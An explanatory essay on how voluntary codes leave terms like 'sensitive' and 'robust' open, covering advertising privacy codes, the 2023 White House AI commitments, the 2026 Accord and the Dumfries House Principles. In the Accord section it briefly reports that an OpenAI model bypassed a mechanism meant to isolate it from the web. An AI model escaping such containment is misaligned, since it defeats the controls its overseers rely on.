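# Vagueness and enforcement in voluntary industry codes on data and AI safety

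## What voluntary codes on data and AI safety are

A voluntary code is a published set of promises about conduct. A firm may join or leave it without breaking a law. Companies that collect personal data have signed codes since the 1990s, and companies that build advanced AI have signed a growing number since 2023. In the United States, privacy codes long served in place of a general privacy law. The legal scholar Rubinstein recounts in *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* how the Department of Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, expressly favoured them as cheaper and more flexible than direct regulation.

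Suppose an advertising company records which websites people visit and uses the record to choose the adverts they see. It joins its industry's code, which lets members use "sensitive" data only after a person has agreed. For other data, members need only offer a way to object. The code doesn't list which data are sensitive, so each member decides for itself. This company decides that a medical diagnosis is sensitive but a month of reading about chemotherapy is not. A rival that has joined the same code decides that the chemotherapy reading is sensitive too. Both firms comply with the code, but only the rival has to get the reader's agreement before using that record.

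Both companies are signatories, meaning firms that have publicly accepted a voluntary code. Sensitive information is personal data that needs extra care under a code, such as health, financial and precise location data. "Sensitive" is an open term because each signatory decides for itself what the word means, and its duty depends on that decision. Monitoring means finding out whether a signatory does what it promised, and a sanction is a penalty for breaking that promise. An open term makes both harder. An auditor who visits the advertising company can check that it asks permission for everything on its list of sensitive information, but the code gives the auditor no basis for objecting to the list.

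Codes for AI developers depend on the term "dangerous capability", which means something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. Often the developer itself decides which capabilities qualify and how much help is substantial.

### Vague words, delegated words and weak duties

People who complain that a code is vague may have any of three different faults in mind.

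A word is vague when it has borderline cases. "Precise location" is vague because reasonable people can disagree about whether it includes a postcode, although coordinates accurate to a few metres clearly count and the name of a country does not. Statutes contain many vague words but still work tolerably well, because courts and regulators settle the hard cases and their rulings apply to everyone.

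A code delegates a term when it leaves its definition to someone else. For example, a clause might cover "sensitive information, as each member defines it in its privacy policy". One member might define the term with a closed list of forty diagnoses, which leaves no borderline cases for that firm. Someone who reads only the code still cannot tell what any member has promised.

A duty can be clear and easy to check but still weak. If a code requires each member to "post a privacy notice on its website", a firm can comply by posting a notice that it sells all the data it collects. Early experience with web privacy in the United States was somewhat similar. The FTC judged websites against the four principles of notice, choice, access and security. According to Rubinstein, the two surveys that the commission reviewed for its 1999 report to Congress showed that more sites were disclosing what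 they did with data, but that sites were still poor at putting all four principles into practice.

These problems also need different remedies. Better drafting or a few worked examples will help clarify a vague word. Where a code leaves a word's meaning to the signatory, those changes help only if someone else writes them. Even an exact definition will not make a weak duty more demanding.

When nobody has authority to interpret a code, each signatory's own reading of a vague term stands by default. The effect is the same as delegating the term's meaning to the signatories, whether or not the drafters intended it. Drafters can therefore leave a term open by saying nothing about who interprets it, as well as by including an express clause.

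### Who writes the codes

Rubinstein puts voluntary self-regulation and direct government regulation at opposite ends of a continuum, with most schemes somewhere in between. Who wrote a code is a fair first guide to where it falls on that continuum.

Trade associations wrote many of the early privacy codes. The Network Advertising Initiative, a group of companies that place adverts across many websites, published principles in 2000 on how its members would profile web users. That July the FTC commended the industry's efforts while repeating its call for "backstop legislation" from Congress, so that online profiling would follow the four principles.

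Governments also negotiate voluntary commitments with companies. The White House announced commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, sixteen companies agreed to safety commitments around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House and major AI developers agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026. In these agreements the government has influence and publicity but no statute to apply. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has since set dates for four of the 2026 commitments. Companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partners by the end of December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by the end of January 2027. Semafor, whose report LaCasse relays, called the deadlines binding, but the consequences of missing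 one are unknown.

A single company can write a code for itself. In AI, this is usually a safety framework, the company's published policy on testing its most advanced models and responding to the results. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the company says it will add safeguards or stop. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counts at least 12 companies with a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Each company writes its own framework, is the only signatory and decides how to interpret it. Test results can still lead companies to act. The report describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025, after tests that the companies ran and judged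 themselves could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon.

In co-regulation, industry helps write the detailed rules and a public authority backs them. For example, a developer may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that it meets duties under the EU's AI Act. An older American example is the "safe harbor" provision of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, under which a company that follows an industry programme's guidelines counts as having complied with the statute.

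Charities and other convenors sometimes do the drafting too, and the newest code of all came about in this way.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited leading figures from the AI industry to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on common principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from the United States and Europe, ran confidential discussions through the autumn and published the resulting principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Contributors included participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as people from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy, according to the foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

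The news site Thesis9 lists the headings of the ten principles in *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). Several are about restraint: prudence at the frontier is "common sense", power should not be unaccountable, human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Others concern who benefits. AI must serve human beings and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it can and should widen access to fulfilling work and to education. One principle extends the rest to the physical world as well as the digital. No company could break the first principle, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, because it is a claim about the world.

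The detail under the headings is more definite. Thesis9, drawing on Politico's reporting, describes "practical implications" attached to each principle. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human wherever AI is involved in the most consequential decisions, such as those in health or justice. Another is that children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. A product that offered no appeal to a human would clearly fall short of the first, at least once somebody had settled which decisions are the most consequential.

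Accounts differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, relaying the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites a report by AI Weekly that no firm formally signed, and that royal sources called the companies' involvement "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation's announcement fits the second account better. It mentions participants and contributors and includes a statement from OpenAI's George Osborne welcoming the principles, but it does not list any firms that accepted them. If no firm signed, the text falls just short of being a voluntary code in the full sense, because no company has promised to follow it, which matters when a critic wants to accuse a firm of breaking a promise.

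There is less doubt about the principles' legal force. LaCasse called their binding nature unclear on the day they came out, but the foundation's stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and Thesis9 found no penalties and no body that checks compliance. Thesis9 expects the principles to matter mainly because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote them back at the companies. That seems a fair estimate, but it depends on the wording being definite enough to quote against someone.

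### The five parts of a clause

It helps to take a promise apart before judging it. A clause in a code has up to five working parts:

- The term that triggers the duty. In the advertising example it is "sensitive"; in an AI code it may be "dangerous capability" or "severe risk".
- The duty itself, which is what the signatory must do or refrain from doing once the term applies: ask permission, run a test, withhold a model.
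- Qualifiers, such as "reasonable", "where feasible" or "proportionate". They adjust how much of the duty the signatory owes, and they are often open terms themselves.
- Who checks. This may be the signatory, a trade association, a paid auditor, a public authority or nobody.
- What follows a breach, from nothing at all through a private warning to expulsion or a fine.

*Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (Infobae, 2026) summarizes a passage of the Dumfries House Principles, drawing on The Guardian's report. According to the summary, absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication (AI systems copying themselves without human help) and attacks on critical systems will require international agreement, and anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards must answer for it. The passage as reported gives no test for when a capability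 becomes dangerous. It implies an unqualified duty to have safeguards but sets no standard for them, so a thin safeguard might be enough. It also doesn't say who would check compliance or to whom a developer would answer for a breach.

The parts of a commitment have to be read together, because a weak part can undermine a strong one. "We will never use sensitive information for advertising" contains about as strict a duty as a code can have, but it barely restricts a company that counts only passwords and bank details as sensitive. Likewise, a commitment that applies in many situations gives little protection if it only requires the company to "take into account" the harm.

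### Why firms sign

The most obvious reason for a company to join a voluntary code is reputation. It can use a badge or a photograph at a palace to show customers, staff and investors that it is responsible. The incentive is partly collective, because a scandal at one firm reduces some of the trust in others. But this shared reputation also tempts firms to stay outside, where they can benefit from the industry's better name without following the code. Rubinstein makes this free-rider problem one of his five criteria for judging such schemes.

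Customer demand may also lead firms to adopt voluntary codes. Rubinstein cites a 2001 monograph in which Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard argued that market forces were "moving rapidly to provide the privacy desired by consumers", with no need for a statute. But the privacy scholar Fred Cate, who was also sceptical of regulation, pointed to studies showing that consumers tend to ignore privacy notices. Consumers who do not read these notices can hardly reward firms for making better promises. Customer pressure is probably stronger when the buyer is another business whose lawyers read a supplier's commitments before signing a contract.

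Some critics think the whole point of privacy self-regulation is to avoid legislation, and the American record gives them some support. In 1998 the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told Congress that industry's efforts were "inadequate and disappointing" and recommended legislation unless firms made significant progress by the end of the year. By 1999 the Online Privacy Alliance had issued guidelines, seal programmes were certifying websites that met certain standards, and a majority of the commission decided that legislation was not yet appropriate. In 2000, after another disappointing survey, the commission voted 3–2 to ask for a law. Congress did not pass one, and under a new chairman from 2001 the commission turned its attention elsewhere. The timing does not prove what any company intended, and online business was growing fast enough to give firms other reasons to reassure the public.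 Still, the codes appeared while firms faced the threat of legislation, and they delayed the commission's request for a law by at least a year.

AI companies may adopt voluntary codes as much to shape the law as to prevent it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. A company has little to change when a law is modelled on its own procedures. The Dumfries House Principles came out days after Anthropic and OpenAI had made public statements on what AI regulation should look like, with a new Congress about to take up the subject. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was pressing for international "guardrails". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, was pleased with the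 principles. But he also told the BBC that companies could not carry on as though the decisions were theirs alone.

These motives can lead firms to make different kinds of promise. A firm that sells to hospitals can profit from a demanding clause that its cheaper rivals cannot meet. If a firm hopes to stop a bill, it needs to offer a clause that legislators will find credible before they vote.

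## How codes leave key terms open, and why

A company can use open terms to get credit for a promise without committing to much. Drafters also have legitimate reasons to leave terms open, and the same phrase can serve both purposes. Two sets of promises that AI companies made at the White House, three years apart, contain most of the ways codes leave terms open.

The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight commitments on testing, security and openness. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Accord fills one page, most of which is quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and an agency report in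 The Free Press Journal. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the term, so the companies signed before it had an official definition.

### Seven drafting techniques

The simplest way to leave a term open is to use it without defining it. The Accord concerns companies "training and deploying frontier models", but the page does not define a frontier model. People in the field use the phrase loosely for the most capable models of the day. Nvidia mostly sells chips but also publishes models, so it has to decide for itself whether any of them count.

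A drafter can also give examples instead of a definition. Under the Accord, companies monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". A company that ignored biosecurity would struggle to defend itself, so the examples set a minimum. But signatories may disagree about whether radiological weapons are an area "like" these.

Some clauses use the signatory's own policy or practice as the standard. In 2023 companies promised a programme against insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property". A firm that protects its trade secrets poorly can keep that promise while protecting its models just as poorly. Clauses that defer to each member's privacy policy at least require the member to put a definition in writing.

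"Robust" and "appropriately secure" are elastic qualifiers, meaning that what they require depends on the reader's judgement. One way to identify such a term is to ask whether any company would promise the opposite. No company would promise weak controls, so "robust" rules out nothing that a company would admit to doing. The word may still be useful inside the company, where an engineer can quote it when asking for a bigger budget.

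Drafters can also use vague verbs. One of the 2023 commitments begins "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments". Attending a single meeting satisfies this wording, and a company that has shared nothing for three years can still claim to be working toward sharing.

A clause can be clear and strict but still cover few cases because its scope is narrow. The 2023 signatories limited their promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that each company had produced.

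A signatory may also keep the right to rewrite its promise. Companies often state in their privacy notices that they can change the notice at any time. The two White House texts have no such line, but both leave the promises open to change. In the 2023 text, the companies only "intend" their commitments to last until regulation replaces them. In the Accord, they agree to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", so the firms with the duties will also write the details.

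### The 2023 commitments, clause by clause

Five of the eight commitments, those on testing, model security, fault reporting, watermarks and public reports, applied only to models covered by the scope clause. The clause excluded every model that a company had already released, so none of the five applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched that March. Because the test was "overall" power, a specialised model for finding software flaws could also fall outside the clause, however dangerous it was at that task.

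Whether the commitments covered later models depended on the meaning of "current". If it meant current at signing, the commitments would cover more and more models, including cheap ones, as the technology improved on the 2023 flagships. If it meant current at each release, they would cover only a model that surpassed all of its company's earlier ones.

The September wording also set a different threshold for each company, because it compared a new model with that company's own best. Suppose one firm's best model scores 90 on some agreed scale of power and a rival's best scores 60. A new model from the rival that scores 70 is in scope, but a more powerful one from the leader that scores 85 is not. The July 2023 version would have covered neither, because it compared new models with the frontier of the whole industry. The September wording at least placed some duties on the less advanced firms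 that joined then.

The most detailed commitment is on red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Companies promised it "for all major public releases of new models within scope", which excluded releases that a company considered minor and models that only its own staff used. They also promised to give "significant attention" to five areas, including help with weapons and a model's capacity to copy itself, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition is circular because companies mostly learn what a model can do by testing it. A company that assumes its model knows little biology could skip the test that would show otherwise.

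Other clauses were firmer than their headings. The one on information sharing opened softly, but in it the companies committed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, and an outsider can check whether a company has joined one. The companies also committed to restrict access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to staff whose jobs required it, and either to offer prizes to people who report faults or to extend an existing reward scheme to cover AI.

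The promise on watermarks, which identify pictures and sound as AI-made, is weaker than it first looks. It applied only to systems in scope, and only to those introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". The text sets no date for developing one, so a slow company could go on releasing unmarked pictures. Companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations, but they would decide how much about dangerous capabilities it was "responsible" to disclose.

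On the whole, the firm duties were the ones companies could meet most easily. No clause required a company to delay or withhold a model, whatever its tests showed.

### The 2026 Accord, clause by clause

The Accord is much shorter, at 308 words according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. It opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits, whose main verbs are "implement", "empower", "partner with" and "designate".

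Accounts differ on whether the document recommends its layers or requires them. AI Central reports that the document uses "should" throughout, and The National Law Review paraphrases the layers in the same way. The Free Press Journal uses "mandate", but that is the reporter's own word and not a quotation. "Should" therefore seems the better reading, which makes the layers a recommendation to every developer of frontier models. The six signatories go further in the closing sentence and promise to follow their own recommendations ("each of our companies are committed to doing this").

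Companies are to "implement" robust internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers want). The controls apply during training as well as deployment, which is an advance on 2023, when testing was tied to public releases. Companies must also "ensure" that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", the strictest wording on the page. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). If the promise is read literally, another such escape would break it.

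Much of the rest depends on the word "intended", a less obvious open term. The company is to "empower" an internal team, and "partner with" an outside auditor or evaluator, to check that its controls are "operating as intended", but the company itself decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a filter to block only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, and the filter does block them. The auditor can then truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even if a slightly cleverer request gets through.

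"Empower" is vague in another way, since a team that can stop a release and a team that can only write memos both have some power. According to the National Law Review, the signatories left open the auditor's qualifications, independence from the company, methods and reporting, and whether anyone outside will see the results.

Each company is also to "designate" an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated". An outsider can easily check that a committee exists. The duty to fix problems is new, because the 2023 companies promised only to look for problems and report them. But nobody has defined "issue", and The National Law Review points out that the directors have no prescribed response to a serious one.

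The White House statement that set the deadlines in December, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mixes firm and soft verbs. Companies agreed to "hire an external auditor", which is plainer than "partner with". But they only "will aim to" have a board committee meet, which is hard to reconcile with Semafor's description of the deadlines as binding. The "minimum internal standards" due by the end of January could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum set by each company.

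### Rules, standards and unfinished contracts

Lawyers and economists have long studied when it is better to leave terms open. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to follow and enforce, because drivers have to guess or pay for advice and courts have to work out what the standard requires.

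The choice between a detailed rule and an open term depends heavily on how often a question comes up. If millions of people face the same question, lawmakers save a great deal of work by answering it once. If it comes up rarely, or each case is different, a detailed rule wastes effort on situations that may never occur. AI codes therefore have a better reason than privacy codes to leave terms open. An advertising network has to decide whether reading about chemotherapy is sensitive every time somebody reads about it, so a shared list of sensitive topics would soon save more work than it took to write. An AI company encounters new kinds of dangerous capability far less often, and each may be very different from the last.

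The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that a contract cannot cover every circumstance, so it matters who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. In their theory, the owner of the asset holds these rights. Under a voluntary code, the owner of the model or database is the signatory, so the people the code is meant to protect have no say in what it leaves open.

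Commercial parties often choose vague terms such as "best efforts" on purpose. Robert Scott and George Triantis explained this in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) as a trade-off between the cost of negotiating terms in advance and the cost of litigating them later. Negotiating every detail is expensive, and most contracts never end in a dispute, so it can be cheaper to leave the details to a judge who will know what actually happened. This works because a court is available to resolve disputes. Drafters of a voluntary code also save negotiating effort by using vague terms, but there is usually no court to interpret those terms later.

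In principles-based regulation, a regulator sets broad aims and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks and insurers in the 2000s, required firms to treat customers "fairly" and expected managers to decide what that meant for a mortgage or a pension. Broad principles can outlast detailed rules, and they make it harder for a firm to obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. But in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black argued that they also depend on trust, and on regulators and firms continuing to discuss what the principles require. Firms that fear being punished in hindsight may ask for detailed guidance and then follow it as though it were a rulebook.

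### The case for open terms

The science of testing AI models was immature in 2023, as the companies acknowledged in the commitments by calling safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry". Naming a particular test for biological risk would have committed every signatory to a method that nobody had properly validated. A wrong threshold can be worse than a vague term, because a company that has met the threshold may feel entitled to stop looking for risks. Precise limits also tempt firms to go right up to them.

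Codes also leave terms open because the technology changes quickly. In 2023, the companies promised to examine whether models could help people find and exploit software flaws. By 2026, the signatories also had to worry about models breaking into systems without being asked. Because the Accord's list of risks is open-ended, a company can add a newly discovered danger without waiting for the six firms and the president to meet again. The National Law Review makes a similar argument about legislation: a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than instructions on how to build a model.

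Open terms can also bring in more members. The six signatories are competitors who disagree about how dangerous their products are. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start that "the whole industry could come to". Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the most prominent advocate of slowing down, also signed, but Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that he stressed it was only "a start". A loose definition that everybody accepts may protect more people than a strict one that half the industry rejects, particularly if firms that had no auditor get one by signing.

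The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that labs can choose specialist auditors without waiting for a government to license them. It also argues that after an accident, the public and the courts would be better able to tell recklessness from an honest failure to foresee a risk.

These are good reasons, but they do not cover every open term in the Accord. Uncertain science can excuse vagueness about biological risk, but not about what makes an auditor "independent". Financial regulators have written rules on auditors' independence for decades, and the signatories could have borrowed some of them.

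The evidence that loose wording attracts members is mixed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Alex Karp of Palantir among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. AMD's absence may mean little because it makes chips. But Amazon and Microsoft both develop models, so the loosely worded one-page accord did not bring in every important developer. Their reasons for not signing are unknown and may have had nothing to do with the wording.

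AI Central offers a less charitable explanation for the loose wording. It argues that the Accord demands less than the signatories had publicly called for that same month, and that all of them already operated all four layers. It adds that if Congress later copied the Accord into law, smaller developers would have to pay to catch up. The claim that every signatory already operated all four layers is probably too strong. Deutscher reports only that several of the practices were already in place, and in December the companies were still agreeing to form teams and hire auditors. But a company that already had a working control could have described it more exactly than "robust".

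### The missing interpreter

The arguments for open terms draw heavily on experience with law, where somebody eventually decides what the words mean. Kaplow noted that a standard can become something like a rule as courts apply it. Once a court has held that 70 miles an hour in fog is excessive, all later drivers know that the ruling applies to them. The process is slow, and American appeals courts sometimes interpret the same statute differently for years, but the Supreme Court can choose between their interpretations.

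A vague legal standard becomes clearer for everyone over time, but no such process exists for the word "robust" in the Accord. Google and Meta each decide what the word means for their own company, and if they differ, neither has to defend its reading to the other or to anyone else. One company's reading in 2027 creates no obligation for a rival, or even for the same company in 2028. The word can therefore become clear inside each firm and still mean different things at different firms.

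Even the Cato Institute, which defends flexibility and admires the Accord, asks which agency or document would settle whether controls are "robust". It worries partly that the executive branch could interpret the word as it pleased and punish a lab it disliked. The lack of a designated interpreter is therefore a risk for companies as well as the public.

Auditors could give the open terms a common meaning if several companies hired the same evaluator and its reports included the criteria it used. But Business Standard found no common auditor or single testing method in the Accord. Nothing obliges the companies to publish what their auditors conclude, and six auditors working in private have no way to correct one another's interpretations.

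The signatories are more likely to develop a shared reading of the terms in their regular meetings. If the "minimum internal standards" due in January are common to all six, they would settle some questions of meaning, as a court would. The companies would still be defining their own duties, and the Cato Institute points out that smaller and future developers are not represented.

Black's earlier work on financial rules suggests that people might come to agree on what a code's terms mean without any formal body. Black argued that a rule's certainty depends less on its wording than on whether the people who apply it share an understanding of what it means. AI safety staff move between the same few companies and read the same papers, so they may well come to agree on what "robust" testing involves. This is probably the best reason to expect meanings to converge. But what professionals agree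 is usual in their industry may not be safe, and under commercial pressure they may settle on a weak reading as easily as a strong one.

Drafters could keep most of the benefits of open terms by naming a body to interpret them and requiring each signatory to publish the interpretation it uses. They could do both before the science matures. The 2023 companies took a partial step by promising to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. The Accord has no equivalent, although its signatories agreed in December to announce a process for putting their controls in place.

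## Who decides what counts as sensitive information

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) has been revising its definition of sensitive information since it published its first principles in 2000. For two decades it mostly moved away from open terms by listing categories, writing guidance on hard cases and reserving the interpretation of its code to its own staff. The White House Accord has no such interpreter. In December 2024 the NAI dropped the definition and told members to look to the law instead.

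### From a ban to a list

In the NAI's first principles, members promised never to build advertising profiles from "personally identifiable information about sensitive medical or financial data", from sexual behaviour or orientation, or from Social Security numbers. The text appears in a message to a web standards mailing list, signed Chris and titled *Add "Marketing" to list of permitted uses in Compliance document*. The ban applied even if the person consented, but it covered only data that identified someone, such as a name or an e-mail address. If a member knew only that a certain browser had visited twenty pages about cancer, it could use that record to choose adverts. The principles also never explained which medical data were "sensitive".

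The NAI's revised code (2008) replaced the phrase with a list: government-issued identifiers, insurance plan numbers, financial account numbers, a person's precise real-time location, and "precise information" about past, present or potential future health. The list applied even if the member did not know the person's name. The revision also replaced the ban with a consent rule, under which members could use sensitive data for profiling once the person had opted in by taking some positive step to agree. It dropped sexual orientation from the list, and a footnote left the details to a later guideline. The NAI (2013) restored sexual orientation and required members to disclose on their websites any standard audience categories they had based on health.

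The 2020 code had the fullest definition. According to the NAI's *Sensitive Information*, health data could be sensitive because of their source or because of the condition they concerned. Anything from a prescription or medical record counted, whatever the illness. Data about cancer, mental illness, sexually transmitted diseases and many childhood illnesses counted even when a member had only inferred the condition from someone's browsing. For conditions not on the list, the NAI (2020) gave members six factors to weigh: how serious the condition is, how narrowly it is defined, how common it is, whether the average person would think it private, whether people treat it with prescription medicine, and whether lifestyle changes can treat it.

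Under that code, two members could still disagree about whether asthma was sensitive, but they could not reasonably disagree about a month of reading on chemotherapy, because cancer was on the list. If they did disagree about asthma, only NAI staff could interpret the requirements, according to the NAI's *Code of Conduct* page.

### Four definitions from 2008 and 2009

The 2008 list was one of several competing approaches. *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses charts to compare four of them side by side. They came from the FTC, the NAI, a coalition of privacy groups that wanted a statute, and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising trade association larger than the NAI.

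| Source | What counts as sensitive | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, February 2009 | No definition. Examples: financial data, data about children, health information, precise location, Social Security numbers | Get express consent |
| NAI, 2008 | Government identifiers, insurance and financial account numbers, precise real-time location, precise health information | Get opt-in consent |
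| IAB, 2009 | Financial account numbers, Social Security numbers, prescriptions, medical records about a specific individual | Get consent |
| Privacy groups, September 2009 | The FTC should define it, and include health, finances, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, personal relationships and political activity | Not collect or use it for tracking |

The IAB's list is the easiest to apply because it names documents and numbers rather than subjects. An auditor can tell whether a file is a prescription. For the same reason, the list leaves out most of what an advertising company knows about a person's health, which comes from browsing and shopping. The privacy groups included that information by counting anything about a person's health "regardless of source". They defined financial information just as broadly, but left the FTC to define categories such as ethnicity and political activity.

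The FTC encouraged industry to write more specific standards, and the NAI had put off the details of its own list. Of the four, only the IAB had a definition that a company could apply without waiting for somebody else, and that definition was the narrowest.

### "Applicable laws"

The NAI stopped enforcing its 2020 code on 1 July 2023 so that it could rewrite its rules around the new state privacy laws. It replaced the code with the *Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024), which took effect on 1 February 2025, according to the NAI's *Privacy Principles for Members* (2025). Nobody enforced the old code's definition of sensitive information during the nineteen months in between.

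The Framework's one sentence on sensitive data requires each member to limit its use of such data to purposes it has disclosed and to which the person has consented "as required by applicable laws", and to add further safeguards, which it does not specify. The NAI declined to define "sensitive personal data" and intends the term to mean whatever the relevant privacy law means by it. Its staff check whether a member has an internal policy for assessing whether data are sensitive. On a literal reading of that check, a narrow policy can satisfy it as easily as a broad one. Staff may recommend improvements, but these are not binding.

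The NAI explained that to write its own definition, it would have to either synthesize "sometimes disparate state law definitions" or make policy choices that might not match the law. The state laws differ in their wording as well as in how many categories they list. The NAI's *Factor Analysis for Health-Related Sensitive Personal Information* (2026), a guide for members, compares the wording on health data. Texas covers data "revealing" a diagnosis. Connecticut covers data that a company uses to identify someone's condition, diagnosis or status, so an incorrect inference can count. California covers data that a company collected and analysed "concerning" a person's health. The privacy think tank CIPL (2025) found that the legal consequences of classifying data as sensitive also vary between states.

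This is a good reason for the NAI not to restate the law in a sentence, but a weaker reason to have no definition at all. A member that asks for consent where its state doesn't require it breaks no law, so a code can be stricter than state statutes. The NAI's code used to be stricter, and in 2008 the NAI told members to follow it wherever it asked for more than the law, unless doing so would be illegal. The NAI is also doing the work that the Framework presents as an obstacle. Its president, Leigh Freund, said in IAPP's *Inside NAI's new Self-Regulatory Framework* that it had been helping members by "synthesizing those definitions". The NAI could therefore have combined the broadest state categories into one list, but members would have had to ask Texans for consent that Texas does not require. Freund was open about not wanting "specific additional requirements that may be different than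 state requirements".

The reason is weakest for people whose states have no privacy law. The NAI (2026) counted twenty states with general privacy statutes in effect. For most residents of the other thirty, the applicable law is federal, and it gives members no definition of sensitive health data to follow. The main federal health privacy law covers doctors, insurers and their contractors, but not advertising companies. The FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices, but its statute does not define sensitive health data. The NAI notes that Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, has argued that Congress should define such categories.

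In more than 70 reviews, the NAI found that nearly all members had an internal policy for classifying sensitive data, but the policies differed. Some members treated anything related to health as sensitive, others missed data that met a legal definition, and others withdrew from states where they thought almost any data might count. The NAI also observed that members' notices were more likely to overstate the sensitive data they handled than to understate it, which suggests that not every firm will choose the narrowest interpretation it can.

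The NAI responded with the Factor Analysis, in which members consider where the data came from, what they contain, how the company will use them, what privacy people expect and what harm could follow. Members need not use it, and usually no single factor decides the matter. The six considerations of 2020 were similar, but they applied only to information not covered by a binding list, which no longer exists.

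### Four records, five answers

Suppose an advertising company holds four records about one person and wants to use each to choose the adverts that person sees on other websites. The person has visited a page on diabetes and bought prenatal vitamins without a prescription. Their phone has reported its location at a clinic. The company has also inferred their political leaning from the news they read. The table shows whether the company must get consent first.

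| Record | NAI, 2008 | IAB, 2009 | NAI, 2020 | Framework, Texas resident | Framework, Washington resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a page on diabetes | Unclear | No | Member weighs six factors | Probably not | Yes, if the company infers diabetes |
| Purchase of prenatal vitamins | Unclear | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if the company infers pregnancy |
| Phone's location at a clinic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
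| Inferred political leaning | No | No | No, but the category must be public | No | No |

The diabetes page is a hard case under the 2008 code because the answer depends on what "precise" means. The page's address is precise information about a disease, but it reveals little about the reader, who may be a student or a worried parent. Under the 2020 code, the member had to weigh the six factors, which conflict here. Diabetes is serious and often needs prescription medicine, which favours requiring consent. It is also common, and some patients can manage it through diet and exercise, which weighs against requiring consent. The case for consent was stronger for a page about type 1 diabetes, because the code listed conditions associated with children.

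In Texas a visit to the page probably isn't sensitive, because it does not reveal a diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers any information that identifies a person's past, present or future health status, so the company will very likely need consent if it files the reader under "diabetes". Some lawyers read the Act even more broadly. According to the NAI, Mike Hintze has suggested that buying running shoes might show that someone is seeking health services.

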